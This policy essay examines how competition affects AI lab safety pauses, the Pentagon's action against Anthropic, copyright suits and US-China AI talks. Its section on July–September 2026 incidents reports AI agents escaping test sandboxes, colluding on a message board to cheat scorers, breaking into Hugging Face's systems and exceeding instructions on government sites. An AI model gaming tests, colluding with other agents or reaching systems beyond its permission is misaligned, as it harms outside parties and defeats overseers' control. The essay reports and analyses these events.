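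Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some precautions do society much less good if only a few developers take them. Semafor reported that by early 2026 the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

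Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest evidence that competition makes developers less willing to bind themselves, since Anthropic gives competition as its reason. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments could be trusted. That conclusion goes too far, because companies have since held back without having promised to.

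### Hurried tests in 2024 and 2025

Reports of hurried testing predate most of these clauses. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4o, then its newest model, to meet a May launch date. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* repeats an anonymous insider's complaint that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees warned in an open letter that the company was racing recklessly for dominance.

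In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on major benchmarks and ChatGPT lost users. Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to drop everything and fix ChatGPT. Built In reports that internal memos show OpenAI rushing out its next model, GPT-5.2, despite known risks. Altman's instruction is good evidence that OpenAI was alarmed about its business, but weaker evidence about which safety tests it shortened, if any.

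Neither launch led to a known disaster. Shorter testing makes a company more likely to miss something, but nobody has shown that OpenAI missed anything important in these two cases. OpenAI's stated standards have also risen since. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

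### Did haste cause the accidents of 2026?

The accidents of July 2026 were much more serious. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. During the tests, groups of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their test environments and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems, then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

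METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the agents' behaviour, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately used an improvised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

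The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they had agreed to study only what the agents did and why. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their findings are not evidence either way on whether the company had moved too fast.

OpenAI describes its own mistakes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a resulting breakdown in early July did not understand what was happening, and hacking tests resumed within days. These tests lacked the monitoring that OpenAI used on much of its other work. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

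Haste could explain all of these mistakes, but so could poor communication between teams at a company with plenty of time. To connect them to haste, we would want evidence that someone asked for a delay and was refused, or that a rival's launch set the timetable. Insiders described this kind of pressure over GPT-4o. OpenAI mentions no such pressure in its account of the July accidents, though a company about to sell shares to the public would have little reason to disclose it.

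The best indirect evidence that competition led OpenAI to limit its monitoring is the computing power that fuller monitoring requires. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring system needs extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Before July, it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Competition gives every company a reason to limit monitoring, because chips used for it aren't available for training. A connection is therefore plausible, but this evidence doesn't show that OpenAI limited its monitoring because of competition.

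Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after Anthropic had accidentally left its models connected to the internet. Every major lab had disclosed some recent cyber incident by then. This could mean that all of them were cutting corners under the same competitive pressure, or that nobody yet knows how to control such models.

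Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, favours the second explanation. In a post quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, he wrote that no lab has a robust solution and that everyone needs more time before building much more capable systems. If so, the industry can be moving too fast even when no company is being careless, and better conduct by one company would not be enough.

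### When companies stopped

OpenAI paused some of its work after the attack, which is a counterexample to the claim that AI companies never stop. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Each project could resume only once it met new security rules. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and work for customers continued, according to Fortune.

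OpenAI found a second reason for caution on 7 August, when it decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. It slowed work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Astra was not involved in the July attack.

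On 20 September another agent got past the restrictions on a training run and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on American government websites during the summer. Three days later it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had released by early September. Its head of safety systems said the update "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and the company worried about what it might do without permission.

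| Measure | How long | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | Stronger isolation of test environments; monitoring whenever advanced models use tools in training or tests |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | Still on hold on 26 August | Smaller runs first, to look for evidence of alignment |
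| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October, counting from the first run it stopped | No live internet in frontier training; a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | OpenAI does not release the model as planned |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Open-ended, from September | Outsiders get access like an employee's; development does not slow |

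The changes to frontier training in the third row come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Some of the new safeguards may slow research more than the pauses did. If monitoring increased the computing power needed for all of OpenAI's research by 20%, the square-root rule from the economic models implies that the research would be about 9% slower, a delay of about a month every year. The real slowdown is probably smaller, because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything.

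Both pauses were short and followed embarrassing accidents, so they show only that a company will stop after a visible failure. The delays to Astra and GPT-6.1 are better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before either model had caused a known accident outside the company.

OpenAI also risked losing staff if it carried on. Several senior people in safety had recently left, including its previous head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Labs compete for staff as well as customers, and competition for staff can reward caution.

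#### Did a rival gain?

Nobody appears to have measured whether a competitor gained from these pauses, and the usual measurements are too rough to detect such a gain. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a complete stop of that length would set a developer back about one point. The two ways of converting the score of the Chinese model Kimi K3 into months of lag differ by nearly two months, which is longer than both pauses combined.

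Anthropic was the company best placed to gain in August. Four days before OpenAI's statement, it had announced that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI may have lost customers as a result, but it was not short of business. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so heavy that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In Karpf's judgement, Anthropic was doing better commercially than OpenAI by then, but it already had two profitable quarters behind it, so a two-week pause can hardly explain its lead.

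A Chinese company is even less likely to have gained much. Anthropic, which was also near the frontier, kept working through August, so a pause at OpenAI could have reduced the American lead by at most the gap between the two companies.

Other companies became more cautious afterwards. By 11 September Altman had told staff that he might seek a joint pause with rival labs, Amodei called for a slowdown that weekend, and Anthropic later delayed its next model. Some economic models predict that rivals will become more cautious when one company holds back. But all the companies were reacting to the same accidents, so we can't tell how much of the change came from OpenAI's example.

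### Rivals at home and rivals in China

Any competitor identified in these cases is American. Altman declared the code red because of Google. Anthropic's executive complained about competitors in general, and the company's policy does not single out China either. In August both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and Freedman thought that how long they held back would depend partly on market pressure.

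Anthropic writes about China at length when it asks for export controls, so it probably isn't avoiding the subject out of tact. The simplest explanation is that companies first notice the rivals that could soon take their customers.

If OpenAI hurries because of Google, an American law that binds both companies would remove much of its reason to hurry, without any agreement with Beijing. How far Chinese labs trail would still limit how long such a law could safely delay them. If OpenAI hurries mainly because it fears a Chinese lab, an American law would not remove that fear and might increase it. The record fits the first case much better, so it supports a common American rule more than the argument that American labs must move fast to stay ahead of China.

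China may affect American AI companies indirectly, through US government policy. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes his reason: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". A government that thinks this way won't impose the common rule that would let American companies stop racing each other, so rivalry with China keeps the domestic race going even if no executive is thinking about Chinese labs.

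### The charge of self-interest

Some critics think the companies ask for common limits because they would profit from them. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since the government would make Anthropic's competitors adopt the testing and auditing it already does. He expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to control it. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes investors making the same charge and adding that a slowdown would threaten open-source AI.

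Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them to be there and can impose large fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators on much lower pay may soon apply to work there, and evaluators on similar pay would depend on the industry's money. He thinks their relationship with the company would resemble that of the auditor Arthur Andersen with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

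This is a strong objection to relying on Anthropic's voluntary step but a weak one to a law, because a law would supply the government force that Karpf says is missing. Amodei has asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The objection applies more strongly to his idea that companies might agree on standards among themselves.

The proposals would also help different companies. Audits and paperwork cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, so established companies might well welcome them as a barrier to newcomers, though Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. A limit on how fast the best models improve would mainly restrict the companies that build them. It could still help the leader by preserving the current ranking, but that doesn't easily explain why Altman, whose company was behind Anthropic by Karpf's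 account, also supported a slower pace.

All of the leading companies might also gain from a slowdown, as they would in Gan's model. An executive could support a common rule purely for the money, and the rule could still make everyone safer. Self-interest is therefore a good reason to distrust what the companies say about details, such as who should be exempt and how long a delay should last, but it is weak evidence that the danger is invented.

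It is also a reason to let other people write the rules. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to enforce existing rules and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. That liability would apply whether or not a company had published a safety policy.

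## Case reports: measures that damage a single developer

Damage that nearly destroys a company can do little harm to its country. Suppose the three leading American labs are seven, six and four months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If the first disappears, the American lead falls from seven months to six. If only the second disappears, the lead doesn't change. The lead falls to four months only if both disappear.

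This calculation uses the gap between the labs at a single moment and leaves a good deal out. If the first lab were advancing 20% faster than the second, its one-month lead would grow to more than three months within a year, and losing that lab would then set the country back correspondingly further. On the other hand, if the second lab got most of the first lab's staff and chips, it might make up the missing month fairly soon.

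Safety could go either way. A careful lab's researchers might join a company that gives them less time and computing power, or its safety work might simply stop. If the lab was the careless one, the same people and chips might end up in better hands. (In theory, having fewer competitors can itself make the survivors a little more cautious.)

The effect on investment could be larger than any of these. If investors decide that a government or a court might ruin any AI company, they may put less money into all of them. Suppose this leaves every American lab with 10% less compute for research. By the square-root rule from the economic models, they would all advance about 5% more slowly, and the country would lose about 0.6 months of progress every year. After two years, the total would be more than the country would have lost from losing the first lab. So someone who claims that harming one company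 helps China usually has to show that the harm spreads to others.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The best-documented case is the Pentagon's decision to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest account of what happened next.

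In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that Congress and the courts had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide its services. Lin pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile.

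Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic under two separate laws. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations), Duffy notes that no company had ever been publicly designated under the first law. The second had been used publicly only once, in 2025, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties.

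Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, given the company no chance to respond first, and misused the law. A Pentagon official had first warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Once it was clear that Anthropic could not access a model after delivering it, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin also cited an email that the same official sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

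The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the other designation. On 25 September it ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, and it rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

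On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and gives an American company less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations get (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

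| Measure | What it did | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin found it retaliatory and ruled against the main agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's announcement the same day | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under a defence procurement law | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
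| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The measure that still stands is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement, which could have cut Anthropic off from any cloud provider or chip supplier that also sells to the military. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers had retreated from that position, telling Lin's court that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

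### Did it help China?

The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Many of these briefs concern free speech or procurement law, but some of Anthropic's supporters also raised competition with China.

Four technology lobby groups, filing together as Industry Trade Associations (2026), argued that treating an American company as a foreign adversary would chill American innovation and embolden China in its efforts to export its own AI. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free markets, pointed out that the United States had invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, nearly 12 times as much as China, but that China was gaining ground through state-led investment. The foundation therefore argued that the government was shutting out a pioneer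 at a critical moment.

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 30 people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, had also warned of consequences for American competitiveness. They work for Anthropic's competitors and had little commercial reason to warn of this, so their warning is more credible than a similar one from Anthropic. After the appeal ruling, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials urged the full court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, those seeking a rehearing argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the American edge in AI.

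Duffy made the comparison with China most directly. Five major Chinese models had come out in the month before the designation, and the US government had not designated any Chinese AI company a supply-chain risk. Duffy concluded that, for American defence contractors, the regulatory risk of using American AI had risen relative to that of using Chinese open-weight models. This is persuasive as a description of the incentive, but contractors who gave up Claude could also switch to OpenAI or Google, in which case the American lead in models would hardly change.

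The government's case was mainly about control of the armed forces. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only brief supporting the government, argued that private companies should not dictate the terms of war (O’Neill, 2026, in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). A supporter of the designation could apply this to competition with China by arguing that a slightly weaker model that commanders can use freely may be worth more in a war than a better one with conditions.

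In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk while the case continued. It weighed the military's need for AI in wartime against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). This is much the same distinction as in the three-lab sum.

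The government has the better argument on the narrow question of America's lead over China. The surviving designation keeps Claude out of certain purchases but does not stop Anthropic from training models, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon shortly after Hegseth's announcement. Even if Anthropic had gone bankrupt, the country would probably have lost no more than Anthropic's edge over the next American lab.

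The critics' case therefore depends on whether the harm spreads. Microsoft told Lin's court that every company dealing with the Pentagon would have to plan for a new kind of risk (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*, 2026). The trade associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies that didn't know whether they had to rebuild products containing Claude's work. After the appeal ruling, one of the associations, CCIA, complained that contractors faced still more uncertainty (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). These harms are real, but they mostly fall on companies that use AI, and they are not evidence that any American lab is training models more slowly.

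The armed forces may also suffer directly, because a leading model helps them only if they can use it. Former service secretaries and senior officers warned that the dispute could keep the latest technology from American troops. This would matter most if Anthropic had the best model for a military purpose such as finding security flaws. Part of the government seems to have thought it did. The federal court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model by about April.

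The designation may well do more damage to safety than to the lead over China. Anthropic insisted on limits and lost a customer to a competitor. OpenAI said its contract kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But Duffy points out that OpenAI can enforce them only by walking away from the contract, which Anthropic had assumed it could do. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to ask for such limits.

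### What it cost Anthropic

Some of the early damage is documented. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about dealing with it, and investors had similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Many defence contractors were looking for ways to stop relying on Claude.

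Anthropic also forecast that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its Pentagon-related revenue, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut these figures in court, but Anthropic made the forecast while it was asking a judge for protection.

The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that agencies had not yet ended its federal contracts. Lin was not persuaded, because her order of 26 March had roughly restored the previous situation. The broadest measures had been in force for only 27 days, so a later rise in Anthropic's valuation is weak evidence of how they would have affected the company over a year.

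We also have no good way to measure the effect of the narrower designation. Demand for AI was growing quickly, so Anthropic could have lost a great deal of business and still grown. The dispute may also have attracted customers who liked Anthropic's position. A comparison with a similar company that the Pentagon had left alone would help, but OpenAI and Google are poor choices because they could gain whatever business Anthropic lost.

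Anthropic's models show no obvious sign of delay. The company announced Mythos on 7 April, five weeks after Hegseth signed the designation, and ten days later Amodei was discussing it with White House officials. But Anthropic must have done most of the work on Mythos before the dispute escalated. A loss of revenue would reduce the computing power available for later models, and outsiders would have trouble telling the resulting delay from an ordinary one.

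### Copyright suits

AI companies have used the argument about China against copyright claims too. In its March 2025 proposals for a national AI plan, OpenAI asked the White House to protect American developers' right to train on copyrighted works under fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI had a good deal of money at stake, because The New York Times and several authors were suing it at the time.

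American judges later gave the companies much of what they wanted. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train Claude on books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled the piracy claims in September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which would have come to $72 billion. Anthropic had raised $13 billion in September, so the maximum award would probably have bankrupted it.

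In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. He thought other authors might succeed with better evidence. He also addressed the fear behind OpenAI's claim, calling it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. Companies that expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars, he wrote, would find a way to pay.

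A rough calculation supports him. If each new frontier model cost $25 billion to train, as Scott Alexander expected of GPT-6, and required another $1.5 billion in payments to authors, the payments would add 6% to its cost. By his conversion from computing power to time, this would shorten the American lead by about 10 to 20 days. A complete ban on training with copyrighted works could do far more damage, because some of the lost data might have no substitute.

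OpenAI was objecting to a rule that would apply to every American developer. If the courts denied fair use to all of them, they would all lose ground to China, and having a second lab would not protect the American lead. A settlement like Anthropic's takes money from one company, and its rivals can carry on.

Lawsuits can destroy a small company. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used AI for legal research, closed in January 2021 and blamed the cost of fighting a copyright suit by the publisher Thomson Reuters. A judge rejected its main fair-use defence four years later. The frontier labs have much more money, so a similar suit is more likely to slow them than to put them out of business.

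### The European investigations

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents during tests. Since August the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law exempts this kind of testing as research.

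The investigations could end without a penalty, and even the largest fine would have a modest effect on the American lead. Under the square-root rule, a company that cut its research compute by 3% for a year to pay the fine would be delayed by five or six days. Losing access to European customers would be more serious, but neither penalty would stop a company from training models in the United States.

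A fine would damage one developer to enforce a law that covers all developers selling in Europe, including Chinese ones. The Pentagon's designation was different because it punished a company for refusing to change its own terms. An industry-wide limit on the speed of AI development would also need penalties for companies that broke it, so someone who opposed every measure that hurts a single developer would have to oppose enforcing that limit too.

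### Sabotage by governments

The measures so far are public, and a court can review them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to go further. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear this proposal could lead to nuclear war.

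Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens other states either way, because the rival may dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may suffer if it loses control. Other states therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it finishes, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to rush to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by telling each other what would provoke a response, and by building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

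If such deterrence worked, it would partly answer the objection about China. American labs could slow down without fearing that a Chinese lab would use the time to gain a decisive advantage, because the United States could threaten to stop that lab. The same threat would restrain an American lab that refused to slow down.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons soon after the paper appeared, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the proposal needs clearer limits that rivals can monitor. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody can see, whereas under this proposal a government would have to strike first, relying on secret and possibly mistaken intelligence about a rival's research progress. If AI research accelerated sharply, the government might not have time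 to decide whether to strike.

In the three-lab calculation, disabling the leading American lab would gain China a month, and the attack would probably unite the United States behind the other two. To remove the American lead, China would have to disable all three, which would look much more like the start of a war. A country with several similarly advanced labs is therefore harder to deter, but its rivals also have less reason to attack any one of them.

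The temptation would be greater if one American project were far ahead and close to finishing, roughly the situation in the FP Analytics warning that Bauschard cites. The United States might reduce this danger by letting China see that it was holding back, but inspections could also help an attacker find targets.

### Unlawful acts by private people

Individuals have threatened AI companies as well. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after a threat from someone who had once been involved with Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI responded that it was committed to non-violence. PauseAI, a larger group that campaigns for an international pause, also rejects violence.

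Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the labs' harshest critics, believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He wants governments to ban its development by treaty and to enforce the ban with military force if necessary, but he has repeatedly said that violence by individuals would be wrong and would not work. Only governments can stop every lab, and an attack on one company would leave its competitors free to continue.

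Such an attack could also endanger the safety researchers who work in the same buildings. And it would give companies an excuse to refuse access to the outside evaluators many of their critics want them to admit.

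## Historical and documentary evidence: whether the rival is racing

People who say that China would exploit an American slowdown can mean that Chinese companies would carry on at their present speed and so close the gap. They can also mean, more strongly, that the Chinese government is already trying to reach superintelligence first and would put more money and chips into the effort as soon as it saw an opening. Even if only the weaker claim is true, a long American slowdown would shrink the American lead. But an agreement is hopeless only if the stronger claim is true, because companies that carry on for ordinary commercial reasons would probably stop if Beijing told them to.

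### What Chinese companies and officials are doing

Alibaba is the best evidence for the stronger claim. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and artificial superintelligence the final goal. He described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. The last stage is the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei. Earlier that year Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. Alibaba is also among the companies reportedly training models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia, so it doesn't seem to be slowing down to the pace that export controls would impose.

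The Chinese government has also put tens of billions of dollars into AI research and created an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. The article reports that China now outspends the United States on research and development, $1.03 trillion to $1.01 trillion, though these totals cover all fields, not just AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while the Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total.

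Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argues that Beijing is pursuing wider use of AI rather than AGI. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get industries to use AI, mostly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Beijing also has not gathered the country's scattered computing power into one project, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state attempt at AGI.

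This is decent evidence against a Chinese state project, but the American government has no such project, and American companies are racing anyway, mostly with private money. Chinese companies could do the same even if their government cares mainly about factories. Published plans also leave out secret programmes.

Something closer to a direct test came in late 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let China buy better American chips. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China didn't want them. A government racing towards superintelligence would presumably have taken every chip it could get. But Beijing may have temporarily accepted slower progress so that Chinese buyers would support Chinese chipmakers. That would suggest patience, and a patient rival could still benefit from a Western slowdown of several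 years.

#### Rules that slow Chinese companies

Beijing restrains its own AI companies. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and those whose services could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. A national safety framework published that month lists loss of control over AI among the risks.

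These rules are some evidence that Beijing would sometimes accept slower AI development in exchange for control. But many of them concern political content, and the 2023 rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. A lab could train a dangerous model for its own use without breaking them, and the argument about loss of control is largely about such models.

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft doesn't help much in showing whether China is worried about dangerous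 models or sees its best models as strategic assets, because a government could want such controls for either reason.

The public record contains good evidence that some Chinese companies want superintelligence and would carry on if American ones slowed. It contains little evidence for the stronger claim that the Chinese government is organising a race to build it.

### How Beijing answered the September proposals

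TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Chinese officials described Amodei's call for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who thought that Amodei and his opponents in Washington shared the goal of containing China.

The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running". American opponents of a slowdown make almost the same claim about China.

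The charge of containment has some basis. In the same essay, Amodei asked for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and wanted American companies to slow down only as far as their lead allowed. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to stay ahead at lower risk. The Global Times article was also written for foreign readers, so it is better evidence of the message Beijing wanted to send abroad than of what Chinese leaders would accept in private.

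#### From the May summit to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments were already talking in private. They had agreed to a new round of AI safety talks when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Reuters later reported that during talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

By September the United States was proposing that each side alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said officials had just held their first dialogue on AI as part of the trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

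Xi Jinping then visited the White House. The two governments set up a channel for reporting incidents and what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, where they would discuss risks and benefits. The next session was due by November. Nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

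Within about a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Even so, on 10 November his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

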